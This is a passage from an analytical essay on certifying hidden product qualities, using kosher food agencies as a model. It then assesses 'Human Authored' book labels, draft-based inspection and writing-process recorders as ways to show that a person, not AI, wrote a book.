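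According to Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, New York City's Department of Markets estimated in 1925 that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not, and trade and consumer groups put the share at 50 to 65%. By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 kosher inspectors for 18,000 food businesses. At five visits a day each, the inspectors would have needed 225 working days to visit every business once.

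Packaged food was little better at first. Manufacturers paid individual rabbis for certification, and many packages carried only the letter K. Shoppers didn't know which rabbi had approved the food, and in many cases no rabbi had supervised anything, according to Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*.

The Orthodox Union (OU), an association of synagogues, built its certification business in response to this weakness. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the service in 1950, promised manufacturers a symbol that shoppers would recognize and trust. Clients paid the central office, which paid its inspectors a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. The OU still wanted the client's fee, but the inspector's pay did not depend on it directly. Between 1945 and 1970, the OU grew from 37 client companies to 475. More than 300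 agencies now certify kosher food, but the OU's symbol appears on over two thirds of the certified items in supermarkets. This roughly fits Strausz's model, since an agency of that size has a lot of future income to lose.

Lytton, a law professor who has written a history of the industry, thinks rivalry keeps the agencies honest. In an article for the Cato Institute, he argues that manufacturers pay for reliable inspection because enough shoppers insist on it, so agencies compete on reliability. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher. Only about 8% of them, or roughly a million people, are religious Jews, but the strictest of these watch the labels closely. Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013) describes how they notice, for example, when a product marked as free of dairy lists milk among its ingredients, and how they spread the news online and through their communities.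 The Regulatory Review reports that they frequently discover problems and alert the agencies.

These shoppers can catch a wrong label or a counterfeit symbol, but they can't detect a forbidden ingredient that isn't listed on the package. The agencies partly rely on each other to catch those. One agency may certify a biscuit that contains a flavoring certified by another. If the flavoring turns out to contain animal fat, both certificates are wrong, so the biscuit's certifier has a reason to find out how careful its rival is. Since 1985 the agencies have also had a trade association, where they set common standards and warn each other about certifiers who fall short.

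An agency whose standards slip can lose business quickly. The Forward's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* recounts that after a scandal at the Rabbinical Council of California (RCC), a rival, Kehillah Kosher, took over some of the RCC's clients, and the RCC invited the OU to audit its operations. The OU reportedly did the audit for free. It had its own reasons to help, since a scandal at one agency makes shoppers doubt the others.

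Many observant Jews believe that causing another Jew to eat forbidden food is a grave sin, even if the eater never finds out. An inspector who believes this also has a religious reason to be honest, even when no one would catch him.

### How good is the kosher evidence?

*Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims* (Lytton, 2023) uses kosher food to build a general model of how to certify credence qualities. Lytton explains persuasively why kosher agencies would want to be honest, but the evidence that their certificates are accurate is much weaker.

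Lytton's main figures come from the OU. Of the half-million products it certifies each year, its legal department investigates about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and takes action in 50, or one for every 10,000 products. Lytton finds these figures credible because the leading agencies regularly publish their mistakes, even though this somewhat harms them and their clients. This is a fair reason to think that they don't hide the mistakes they know about, but it is little evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports also made the plants look clean, and only the repeat checks showed otherwise. An equivalent test of kosher certification would be to send independent inspectors unannounced to a random sample of certified plants, but Lytton cites no such test. He does cite New York State's data on kosher fraud, the only government figures available,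 as further support.

The comparison with the 1920s is not quite fair either, because the early estimates were for meat and most of today's certified products are packaged foods. A kosher slaughterhouse needs a trained slaughterer and constant supervision, so a dishonest butcher saved a lot on every pound. A factory can spread the cost of occasional inspections over hundreds of thousands of packages, so it saves almost nothing per package by cheating. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the shift to packaged foods rather than from better certifiers. Lytton himself describes this change in costs.

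He also acknowledges that no objective benchmark exists, because rabbis disagree about what the law requires. This matters less for outright fraud, such as selling pork as kosher, which no rabbi accepts. But when an agency approves a doubtful ingredient, it is hard to tell whether the agency was careless or followed a more lenient ruling.

Client-paid audits have failed in other parts of the food industry. A private firm rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof. Few shoppers know or care which firm audits a peanut factory, so a lenient auditor has less to fear from them than a kosher agency does when its symbol is on the packet.

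### When auditors report truthfully

An auditor has good reason to tell the truth when her pay doesn't depend on the verdict, the fee covers the cost of a proper inspection, and a false report would probably be discovered and hurt her more than losing the client's goodwill. Clients can still pay for the audit. Underwriters Laboratories, an American fire-safety certifier that Lytton also studied, charged manufacturers the same for products that failed as for products that passed.

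A certifier's reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even if the certifier is large. Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, even markets with very few auditors have not produced reliably accurate reports without regulatory oversight. An auditor's mistakes can hurt her reputation only if outsiders can discover them, as some kosher shoppers can. Shared beliefs may also help, but an authors' union that certifies books would be judging the members who pay its dues.

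Much of the Gujarat system could work for books. A certifier could assign inspectors at random, pay them a flat fee, and have a second inspector repeat one in five inspections. The repeats would expose an inspector who passed books without opening the files. If an inspection of drafts costs $500, the repeats would add an average of $100 per title.

The auditors in Gujarat, in the supplier factories and in the kosher plants all had something physical to measure or inspect. A second inspector could sample the same chimney and get a reading independent of the first inspector and the owner. But if a novelist has faked her drafts well, they will fool a second reader as easily as the first. Repeat checks can expose lazy and dishonest auditors, but not a lie that an honest auditor would also believe.

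Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might help with this. An employer secretly changes something an inspector is supposed to notice, and sees whether he reports it. A certifier could commission machine-written novels with faked drafts, submit them under invented names, and count how many its inspectors caught. If they caught three out of 20, the certifier would know that *d* was about 15% for that kind of fraud, and could set its audit rate and penalties accordingly.

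## The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark

The Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, lets authors put its "Human Authored" logo on a book if they sign a contract stating that a person wrote the text. The Guild does not test manuscripts, so it has no inspectors who might be lenient. The label is a self-declaration, which the Guild backs with an identity check, a public register and the threat of a lawsuit.

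### From application to logo

The Guild launched the scheme for its members in January 2025. At first only books by a single author qualified, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025). In March 2026 the Guild opened it to non-members with books published in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

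The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes the process. A non-member first proves her identity to Veriff, an online identity-checking company. Members skip this step because the Guild verified them when they joined. The author then enters her book's details and signs a license agreement promising that the book meets the Guild's definition. Registration costs non-members $10 per title and is free for members. The author receives a registration number and downloads the logo, which she may print on the cover or the copyright page. If a book has several authors, all must sign before any of them gets the logo.

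One registration covers the hardcover, paperback and ebook. A translation, an audiobook narration or a heavily revised edition needs its own. Anyone can search the register by title, author or number.

In its launch announcement, the Authors Guild also limited each author to ten titles a year, barring special permission. Publishers can license the mark for batches of titles at a discount once the Guild has approved them.

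Someone who wanted to label 300 machine-written novels under the yearly limit would need 30 years, or 30 people willing to lend their identities. But he could label ten in a year for $100, and earn $2,000 if each label brought in the $200 premium from the earlier example.

The figure of 5,000 titles is a poor measure of how many new books carry the mark, because the Guild certifies books of any age. Readers already know that a person wrote a novel published in 1995, so a signature adds no information.

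### Which uses of AI the mark allows

The Guild's definition concerns only the text. One or more people must have written all of it, except for a "de minimis" amount, a legal term for an amount too small to matter. The Guild follows the US Copyright Office here, which requires authors to exclude any larger amount of AI text from a copyright application. It doesn't give a percentage, but its guidance covers the common cases:

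| Use of AI | The Guild's rule |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Allowed |
| Research | Allowed |
| Title, index or table of contents | Allowed |
| Brainstorming and outlining | Allowed "only at a very high level" |
| Developing characters and plot | Against the spirit of the scheme |
| Rewriting full sentences | Barred beyond a trifling amount |
| Cover art | The mark may not appear on it |

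The rule on plot is the least clear. The launch announcement says outlining with AI does not disqualify a book. The FAQ is stricter and says using AI to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even if no AI text appears in the book. But it also says the definition applies only to the text. A novelist who worked out her plot with a chatbot and then wrote every sentence herself could reasonably think she may sign. James Folta, writing for Lit Hub, called the exceptions "a little disappointing" and wanted the Guild to draw a firmer line.

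Some other labels set a minimum share of human work. Not by AI offers badges for books, films and websites if people made at least 90% of the work, but it doesn't check, according to Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?*. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes one service that planned checks and another that performs them. Authortegrity set its threshold at 50%. It planned to combine an AI detector with identity checks, the author's publishing history and, where necessary, early drafts, but had put its app on hold by January 2026. Verify My Writing charges up to $90 to run the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and another $10 for certificates.

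| Label | Standard | Check on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored | People wrote all but a trifling amount | None |
| Not by AI | People made at least 90% | None |
| Authortegrity (on hold) | People created at least 50% | AI detector, sometimes drafts |
| Verify My Writing | Score of at least 95 out of 100 | AI detector |

If the percentages refer to words, a 90,000-word novel could contain 9,000 machine-written words and still qualify for Not by AI's badge. Under Authortegrity's rule it could contain 45,000, which few readers would expect of a book labelled as human work. The Guild's standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of "Human Authored". It is also harder to enforce, because an outsider is much more likely to notice 45,000 machine-written words than 500.

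### Human Authored in Britain and Canada

The Society of Authors, the Guild's British counterpart, launched its own Human Authored logo in March 2026. *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) reports that the society acted because the government had not. Authors and publishers can download the logo for books whose authors did not generate text with AI. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, the Canadian novelist John Degen (2026) writes that he used the British scheme in May for his mystery *Seldom Seen Road*. He signed a legal declaration that he had not used generative AI to create the text.

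Degen also helped set up the Canadian version, which the Writers' Union of Canada launched in November 2026. Close to a hundred authors had registered by the morning after he announced it. The union has almost 3,000 members.

The Writers' Union of Canada limits its *Human Authored Program* to members' books published since 2020, reasoning that machine-written books were extremely rare before then. Co-authored books and anthologies don't qualify, according to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

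The Canadian definition requires the text to be the author's "own intellectual creation" and not the product of AI prompts. It allows AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and any other use that does not generate text. The novelist who worked out her plot with a chatbot therefore has clearer permission to use the label in Canada than in the United States. But the Canadian definition does not mention the trifling amount of generated text that the American one tolerates. Both labels use the words "Human Authored", so a reader with a book from each country would have no reason to suspect that the definitions differ.

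A German-language label covers more than the text. In October 2026, 18 publishers of children's books, including Ravensburger and dtv, presented a joint mark at the Frankfurt Book Fair. *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein* (Hesse, 2026) quotes its wording, which means "By people: written, designed, checked". For a picture book, this claim is much more useful than the Canadian one, which does not cover the pictures.

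### When the editor used AI

Some authors won't know whether their own books qualify. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, wrote about the Guild's scheme in March 2026, and one of her readers replied with the case of an author who has worked on a manuscript for years. The author's first editor may have used AI. A chatbot may have helped the author rewrite a paragraph in the third draft, and she may have deleted the conversation.

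Suppose the novel has 90,000 words, and the editor secretly had a chatbot rewrite 300 sentences of about 15 words each. The author accepted all the changes, about 4,500 words or 5% of the book. In later drafts she replaced half of those sentences with her own, so about 2,250 machine-written words remain, or 2.5%.

The book would meet the thresholds of Not by AI and Authortegrity. It probably fails the Guild's test, because the FAQ bars rewriting full sentences with AI beyond a trifling amount and makes no exception for editors. The author could argue that 150 sentences are trifling in a long novel, but relying on that would be risky. The book probably fails in Canada too, since the chatbot generated text. The Canadian union says it can't advise on individual works, so the author would have to decide for herself.

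It is unclear how liable an author is if she signs in good faith and her book turns out to contain AI text. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Friedman that an author is liable if she registers a book that she knows contains AI text. The FAQ doesn't include that condition and treats any breach of the definition as a breach of the license. Writer Beware quotes a clause from the 2025 agreement that requires an author to stop using the mark as soon as her book fails to meet the requirements, whether or not the Guild has told her. She must also notify distributors and customers if the Guild asks. An author who acted in good faith might therefore avoid damages but still have to stop using the mark and notify her booksellers.

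She could reduce the risk by asking her editor, in writing, whether he used AI. Austrian publishers likewise adopted a model contract requiring disclosure, and told the news agency APA that a blanket AI-free sticker is unworkable, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing tools and so has an interest in reporting that such stickers don't work, but the case of the careless editor supports the publishers. A disclosure, unlike a sticker, can state that a chatbot rewrote 150 sentences. However, if the disclosure is in a contract, the publisher learns about the AI use but the reader may not.

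### Friedman's criticism and Rasenberger's reply

Friedman wrote that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She is a member of the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it, so she had little to gain from attacking it. She worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who are not quite candid, or who believe their own use of AI is acceptable. At a writers' conference that month, she talked to small presses that had been running Pangram on their authors' work. She guessed afterward that 25 to 50% of books, nonfiction in particular, would soon contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. This is only an impression from a few conversations, and the Guild may allow some of that assistance. But if it is even roughly right, many authors should hesitate before they sign.

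She also doubted that the label would sell books. She knew of no study showing that certified books were worth more in the market, and publishers did not seem eager to certify theirs. She thought the mark mainly appealed to writers who felt angry or insecure. Her copyeditor, an avid reader of fiction, disagreed and said she would value a signal that a book was entirely human work, provided it meant more than that the author had "passed the captcha".

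Rasenberger replied that the Guild created the mark because members asked for it. The Guild would rather have labels on AI books, but Congress has not required them. Amazon makes authors disclose AI-generated content but keeps their answers private. In her experience most authors are honest, and few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a voluntary logo. A liar would breach a contract, infringe the Guild's trademark and probably commit consumer fraud. She added that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises that nobody tests in advance.

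The FAQ makes the same argument with an example from publishing. Every author who signs a book deal promises that the book is her own work, and publishers don't verify this before they sign. But if she copied another writer's novel, that writer may recognize it and has a strong reason to complain. If a machine wrote a chapter, usually no one complains, because the readers who paid for it don't know and the AI company has no reason to object.

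Rasenberger has a better point about motive. An author who used AI can choose not to apply for the mark, and she loses little by going without it as long as it adds little or nothing to sales. Most of the certificates are therefore probably true. Friedman's doubts about the label's market value support this, since authors have little reason to lie for a label that doesn't help sell their books. They would have more reason to lie if readers began to pay more for certified books.

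### How a false certificate would come to light

The easiest misuse to catch is a logo on a book its author never registered. Anyone can look for the title in the register, and the Guild can then send a warning letter or ask Amazon to remove the book, even if it doesn't know how the book was written.

An author who registers a book containing AI text is much harder to catch. The Guild says it needs at least one staff member to monitor misuse, and it asks authors and readers to report what they find. A reader might notice a chatbot's reply left in the text, or a former editor might disclose the AI use. The Guild does not test manuscripts in advance because, according to the FAQ, no truly reliable test for AI text exists. For the same reason, it would struggle to judge whether a complaint was true, although the best detectors now catch most wholly machine-written text.

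False complaints are also likely. Friedman notes that people already use the accusation as an insult on social media, and she fears that authors will report rivals they dislike. An honest author who keeps no drafts would have trouble proving that she wrote her book herself.

Two existing records could help expose false claims. An author who tells Amazon that her book contains AI-generated text, but tells the Guild that it doesn't, has lied to one of them. Comparing the answers would be easy if Amazon agreed to share them. Copyright registrations are public and could reveal a similar contradiction, since applicants have to exclude AI-generated text from their claims. Neither comparison would catch an author who gives the same false answer each time.

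A lawsuit could produce better evidence, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. The Guild could ask for drafts, emails to editors and chatbot histories, which would often settle the question. But it would have to sue first, based on a suspicion.

Rasenberger says any lawsuit would cost six figures or more, and that the Guild has no litigation fund. It plans to build one from fees. An identity check costs about $2, which leaves $8 from a non-member's first title. At that rate, the Guild would need 12,500 such titles to save $100,000, even if it spent nothing on staff or software. The first 5,000 titles contributed nothing, because only members could register them and members don't pay. The Guild could use other income to sue someone as a deterrent, but it can't afford to sue often.

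The Guild might not recover much either. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and the Guild would struggle to show how much money it lost because of one false logo. In a trademark case, a court can also award the infringer's profits, but most books earn little. If a novel brought in $4,000, most of the "hundreds of thousands" would probably be lawyers' bills. Readers have even less reason to sue, since each has lost at most the price of a book.

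Under the formula for deterrence, the chance of exposure needed to stop an author from lying depends on how much she thinks exposure would cost her. If she thinks it would cost $200,000, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to stop her from lying for a $200 premium. If she expects to lose only the $4,000 the book earned, the chance has to be one in 20. The larger figure will probably frighten scrupulous authors more than experienced cheats. One of Friedman's readers, an unpublished author, wrote that she was "terrified of making a mistake" and worried about merely looking at a sentence her software suggested.

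At least for authors with a reputation to protect, losing it is a more realistic threat than losing a lawsuit. The identity check also makes it harder for a seller the Guild has caught to return under a new pen name.

Neither the FAQ nor the launch announcement gives the number of complaints, lawsuits or revoked certificates. Figures like those the Orthodox Union has disclosed for its kosher symbol would help readers judge the Guild's enforcement, although a report of no revocations would not show whether authors had been honest or nobody had checked.

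Random checks would be affordable. At Verify My Writing's top price of $90, scanning one title in ten would add an average of $9 per title. Rasenberger says the Guild may start using detection software once it finds a product that won't wrongly accuse human authors, and that fees would then probably rise.

### What US law requires of the owner

The Guild's application to register the mark was still pending in March 2026, but the Guild's FAQ now describes the mark as registered. Under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, a certification mark can certify the origin or quality of goods, or how they were made.

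In return, the owner must control how others use the mark, and it may not produce or sell the goods it certifies. It may not let anyone use the mark for another purpose, such as ordinary advertising of the owner's services. It must also certify anyone whose goods meet the standard. If the owner fails in any of these duties, a person harmed by the registration can ask to have the registration canceled.

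A members-only scheme is hard to reconcile with the rule against discrimination, so admitting non-members made the Guild's position safer. A rigid limit of ten titles could also conflict with the rule, because an author's eleventh book may meet the standard as well as her first. The Guild's willingness to make exceptions reduces that risk.

The duty of control is the harder one to meet for a scheme that relies on signatures. The Act does not expressly require an owner to test every product. In *Midwest Plastic Fabricators v. Underwriters Laboratories* (1990), a federal appeals court held that an owner must take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled, but that its control need not be perfect. Underwriters Laboratories, the fire-safety certifier, did send inspectors to factories, however. A challenger could argue that the Guild does not control a mark if it never examines the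 books that carry it. The Guild could answer that it verifies identities, keeps a register, acts on complaints and has no reliable test to apply. That answer will become less convincing as detectors improve.

Rasenberger compared the mark to gluten-free labels and to Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances. Energy Star is an unfortunate example, because it once relied heavily on manufacturers' claims about their own products. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, submitted 20 invented products from fake companies. Fifteen got the label, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The program has required independent testing since 2011.

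### Degen's promise to the reader

Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about dubious services, objects to calling such schemes certification. It argues that they are inherently deceptive because most readers will assume somebody has verified the claim. Lit Hub's report suggests that this worry is justified. It told readers that authors "submit their work for third party verification", when the third party checks only the author's identity. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* adds to the confusion by describing the register as a place where anyone can "verify a book's human origins", when a search can confirm only that the author signed.

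Degen defends the mark differently. He accepts that it proves nothing. "My Human Authored declaration is not about proof", he writes. "It's about a promise." He has years of drafts that would support his claim, but no interest in a contest to prove he is human. He dislikes the people who run prize-winning books through AI detectors without the authors' permission, and says many of their early targets were emerging authors of color. His promise is to readers, such as those he saw queuing in the sun to enter the Guadalajara book fair.

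This claim is easier to defend than the one Friedman attacked. It suits an established author such as Degen, whose readers can look up his earlier work and his publisher. But a dishonest author can make the same promise under the same logo, and a reader in a bookshop can't tell the two apart.

If the mark conveys only the author's word, a sentence on the copyright page could do the same. The logo adds the support of an authors' organization, and readers may take that as a sign that the organization has checked. The Writers' Union of Canada encourages this reading when it describes its program as "consumer assurance". Degen's subtitle, "Look for the union label", recalls a slogan of American garment workers. Their union had contracts with the factories, so it could find out whether its members had sewn a dress. The Writers' Union can confirm that a member signed the declaration, but it has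 no similar way to find out how she wrote the book.

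## Books by People and the inspection of drafts

Books by People, a British company, sells a certification service to publishers. It examines how an author wrote a book before granting it a label, and it calls the books it certifies "organic literature".

The company's definition, as Rare Book Monthly quoted it in November 2025, covers the ideas as well as the text. A book's "structure, voice and character development" must come from the author, and AI may help only with spelling or formatting. Unlike the Canadian label, this definition forbids developing a plot with a chatbot, though such a breach would be hard to catch.

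### From certifying publishers to certifying books

When Books by People launched in October 2025, it certified publishers. Each publisher filled in a questionnaire about its workflow, use of AI and editorial control, according to The Hustle's *In the AI age, human-made is the new organic*. The company then checked a sample of recent titles, signed declarations and the publisher's editorial practices. A publisher that passed could put the stamp on its covers. Publishers Weekly (2025) lists four founding partners, all independent British presses: Galley Beggar Press, Snowbooks, Bluemoose Books and Scorpius Books.

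Such a certificate is mainly evidence about procedures. A certifier can confirm that a publisher asks its authors about AI and that its editors follow a book through several drafts, but an author can lie to a careful editor. If one of a publisher's 40 titles is secretly machine-written, a random sample of five has only a one in eight chance of including it, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. Similarly, American organic inspectors could tour a farm's healthy fields without learning that most of its grain came from elsewhere.

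Books by People now reviews each book. The publisher registers and gives an interview, and the company then examines the manuscript history, rights agreements and a "signature analysis", according to Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, a Norwegian report based on a Swedish trade magazine. The company also asks for "creation accounts", apparently the author's description of how she wrote the book. A book that passes gets the mark and an entry in a public directory, which readers can reach through a QR code.

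The scheme is still very small. Five publishers had joined by October 2026, and the first books with the registered mark were due by the end of the year, according to 蕃新聞's *買書還要驗明正身* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on WIRED. By comparison, the Authors Guild had certified 5,000 titles by March.

Books by People bases its fees on a publisher's annual turnover and the number of titles it wants to certify, and gives prices only on request. Like any business paid by its clients, it has a financial reason to keep them happy. One of its advisers is also a co-director of Galley Beggar Press, which was due to publish the first stamped book, Gonzalo C. Garcia's *Telenovela*. British law bars a business from owning a certification mark for goods of a kind it supplies, as *Certification Marks* explains, but an adviser doesn't own the mark. The company could address this conflict by excluding advisers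 from reviews of their own presses' books.

Books by People has not advertised a penalty for a publisher whose certified book turns out to contain AI text. As the mark's owner, it can withdraw permission to use the mark and sue anyone who keeps using it. The publicity would probably do the publisher more damage. A small literary press with 20 certified titles would face doubts about all of them, so it has more reason than a single author to question how a book was written before submitting it.

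The company applied for its certification mark in November 2025, and the regulations governing the mark's use are open to public inspection at the Trade Marks Registry, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026). The Trade Marks Act 1994 requires these regulations to state what the mark certifies, how the owner tests for it and what fees the owner charges.

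The company advertises that the government's Intellectual Property Office has examined and approved these regulations. That approval is weaker support than it sounds, because the office doesn't check individual books or test whether the company's reviewers can spot a machine-written novel. According to the office's manual, *Certification and collective marks*, examiners first check whether the mark is distinctive, deceptive or too similar to another mark, and then examine the regulations.

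### What the signature analysis probably is

The company doesn't define "signature analysis" on its website, but it seems to mean an analysis of prose style, not of handwriting or digital signatures. *Books by people vs books by AI* (2025), by a member of the company's advisory board, describes the text analysis planned at the time as a system that looks for "AI weirdness versus the subtle characteristics of human writing". The adviser had the company run *A Tale of Two Cities* through a prototype, and the novel passed. This shows that the prototype didn't misjudge one famous Victorian novel, but not that it can detect AI writing, because software that passed every book would have given the same result.

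The signature analysis is hard to reconcile with the company's opinion of AI detectors. Esme Dennys, a co-founder, told Publishers Weekly that the company had rejected them because they make mistakes and are too easy to fool. The company says on its website that its own process "maps the clear signs of humanity". But software that rates a finished text 90% likely to be human work also rates it 10% likely to be AI work. If the signature analysis does this, it is an AI detector, and publishers should ask for its error rates. The company has people review the result alongside the author's records, so a wrong score need not determine whether a book is certified.

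### What each kind of record can show

Detectors have to work from the finished text, and a finished page "carries no memory of how it got that way", as the novelist Avis (2026), in *Show Your Receipts*, puts it. Process evidence could supply what is missing, but each kind has gaps:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | How the text changed | Who wrote the first version |
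| Version history | When passages appeared, and whether someone pasted them in | Whether typed words came from another screen |
| Notes | That somebody worked on the ideas | Whether a chatbot suggested them |
| Dated messages | That the author discussed the book at the time | Who wrote the sentences |
| Contracts | Who promised that the work was original | Whether the promise was true |
| Typing logs | When and how fast the words went in | Where the words came from |

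Notes, messages and drafts are more convincing together than separately. Suppose an author's notes from March describe a drowned sister. In April she complains to a friend that the sister isn't working, and in the June draft the sister is gone. To fake this, she would have to keep the three records consistent and either plan the message in advance or persuade the friend to lie. Records that other people hold are especially useful, because the author can't quietly change them later. The date on a file on her own computer is much weaker evidence, since she can reset the clock.

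The age of a draft can also help show that a person wrote the book. A complete draft that an editor received by email in 2015 is close to conclusive evidence, because no AI system could write a novel then. This kind of evidence isn't available for new books.

Some authors now publish livestreams and time-lapse videos of themselves writing, according to disassociated's *Authors take to TikTok to prove they are not using Generative AI* (2025). Like a typing log, these videos can't rule out that the author is copying AI-generated text, unless the camera also shows everything the author is reading.

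Even detailed records of drafting may not settle a dispute. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) recounts that the novelist Jerry Falade lost a book deal although he said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages. In Quebec, Thélyson Orélien stopped compiling evidence that he had written his novel without AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). By then, the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism had put the book out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, a leading French literary award. His decision is not evidence that he used AI, because an innocent author might also give up if he thought no document would persuade his accusers.

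A writer can keep good records and still use AI. In Fortune (2026), an award-winning memoirist who openly used AI writes about "receipts" kept in plain-text files connected to the AI model Claude. An inspector who only confirmed that the files existed would learn nothing about who wrote the memoir.

### Software that records writing

Several companies sell authors a more systematic record. In November 2026 WIRED looked at Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera, and 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026) summarizes WIRED's report in Chinese. Between them, the companies say their products record typing and a document's history, and give a text a dated digital fingerprint. Grammarly Authorship, from the company behind the writing assistant, sorts a document's text by origin, such as typed, pasted or AI-generated. Ellipsus, which makes a writing program, promotes a feature called Emboss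 that shows readers something of how a text developed, and compares this to painters filming their work in progress.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. A toy version numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds up the results. "Cat" gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 20 × 3 = 65, and "act" gives 67. Real hashes are much longer, so in practice two different files never share one, and nobody can work backward from the code to the text.

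A timestamp is a dated statement from an outside service that it received a particular hash. Suppose an author timestamps a draft on 3 March, and a year later somebody doubts her. She hands over the draft, and the doubter calculates its hash again. If the hashes match, the draft existed on 3 March and nobody has altered it since. Some recorders also calculate each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash, so rewriting a sentence in January's record changes every later hash.

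The codes would match just as well, however, if a chatbot had written the draft on 2 March. ObraVera's developers admit that their product can show who registered a text and when, but not whether AI wrote it. *Proof of Process* (2026), an IETF draft proposal for an internet standard, similarly states that digital signatures prove consent and timestamps prove existence, but that neither proves the time and attention that went into a document. The proposal tries to provide that evidence by recording the writing process continuously. It was a work in progress, due to expire in August 2026.

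### Retyping a machine's text

An author can retype a machine's text while the software records her. Max Spero, who runs the detector company Pangram, raised this objection with WIRED and added that a program could do the typing. The objection is sound, though his company sells a rival kind of evidence.

Retyping a machine-written novel of 90,000 words at 40 words a minute takes 37.5 hours, or about $560 of work at $15 an hour. An honest author who already works at a keyboard spends almost nothing extra on a recorder. If the label is worth $200 a book, the recorder makes it unprofitable to fake a whole novel, as long as the cheat has to type it by hand. But retyping one machine-written chapter of 5,000 words takes only about two hours, or $31 of work, and an author who took only her plot from a chatbot has nothing to retype.

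Makers of recorders reply that people type in bursts, hesitate and correct themselves in ways that are hard for a program to imitate. Some designs tie the record to a particular computer, and others make it impossible to produce six months of records in less than six months. These measures work better against programs than against people. A person copying from a screen types with a human rhythm, though she probably pauses and deletes less than someone composing. Her log might look suspicious, but so would the log of an honest novelist typing up a chapter she wrote in a notebook. The minimum recording time slows a forger down, but he can run 100 recordings at once.

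### What an inspection costs

A rough estimate shows why few schemes read drafts. Suppose an inspector reads 250 words a minute, costs $50 an hour including overheads, and spends another three hours checking the notes and contract, talking to the author and writing up her decision.

| What she reads | Reading time | Total time | Cost | Full-time staff for 5,000 titles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
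| 10,000 words from each of three drafts | 2 hours | 5 hours | $250 | 14 |
| Three complete drafts of 90,000 words | 18 hours | 21 hours | $1,050 | 58 |

Books by People calls its review "short" and says certification is quick, so the review's cost is probably closer to the first row than the second. Even that would be too much for a book whose label brings in $200. Inspecting a random tenth of titles would bring the average cost down to $25 across all titles. By the formula for deterrence, this would deter a cheat who stood to lose $10,000, provided an inspection had at least a one in five chance of exposing her. Every author would still have to keep her drafts in case the certifier chose her book.

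Authors spend time on this as well. In *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, Illingworth (2026) recommends an audit trail whose two most important steps take 20 minutes. That seems realistic for an author who saves files as she goes, but one who has to reconstruct two years of work after an accusation would need much longer.

Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild told WIRED that it is unreasonable to make authors produce extra evidence that they are human, and that the Guild opposes forcing them to use such tools. Jane Friedman doubted that publishers and agents would widely accept a system that takes extra time or money. Fortune quotes her as preferring to judge writers "based on output, not process". That is a sensible policy for a prize that rewards good writing, but it doesn't help a reader who wants a book written by a person.

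### What inspectors would see

Drafts contain things that authors chose not to publish. A memoirist's early draft may name an uncle whom her lawyer told her to leave out. Her messages with friends belong to those friends too. A typing log can be worse, because it may include every sentence she deleted, and even her credit card number if she forgets to switch it off before buying something online.

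Software can keep a writer's text private by storing only hashes and timings. An earlier version of the IETF proposal asks for evidence that anyone can verify and nobody can secretly alter, without capturing the text itself. But an inspector who sees only that somebody typed for 400 hours can't judge whether the drafts make sense.

As a compromise, the author could timestamp a hash of each chapter's drafts and keep the drafts herself. The inspector would later pick a few chapters and ask to see their drafts. The author couldn't rewrite them to suit the inspector, because the hashes would no longer match. If she had no drafts for ten of her 30 chapters, an inspector who chose three chapters at random would pick at least one of the ten 72% of the time, while seeing only a tenth of the material. However, a cheat who had timestamped faked drafts would still pass.

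Some honest authors have little evidence of how they wrote their books. Many overwrite a single file until it is finished. A keyboard recorder captures only the typing up if an author writes by hand, and it misses most of the work if an author dictates. Writers also switch between documents and record ideas on their phones, so even a willing author may end up with an incomplete log. Books by People also relies on publishers, so self-published authors seem unable to apply unless the company accepts them as publishers.

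If one honest author in ten lacks usable records, a certifier that strictly requires them would turn away 500 of 5,000 titles by honest authors. A certifier using a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work would turn away 50. Being refused for lack of evidence is less damaging than being called a cheat, but only if the certifier keeps refusals private or explains the reason.

### When a machine can write the drafts

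Drafts used to be good evidence because faking them took nearly as much work as writing a book. A model can now write a clumsy first version, a better second one and a set of notes for very little money. Suppose a certifier receives 1,000 books, of which 900 are honest and 100 are not, and approves every book that comes with convincing drafts. Nine tenths of the honest authors have such drafts:

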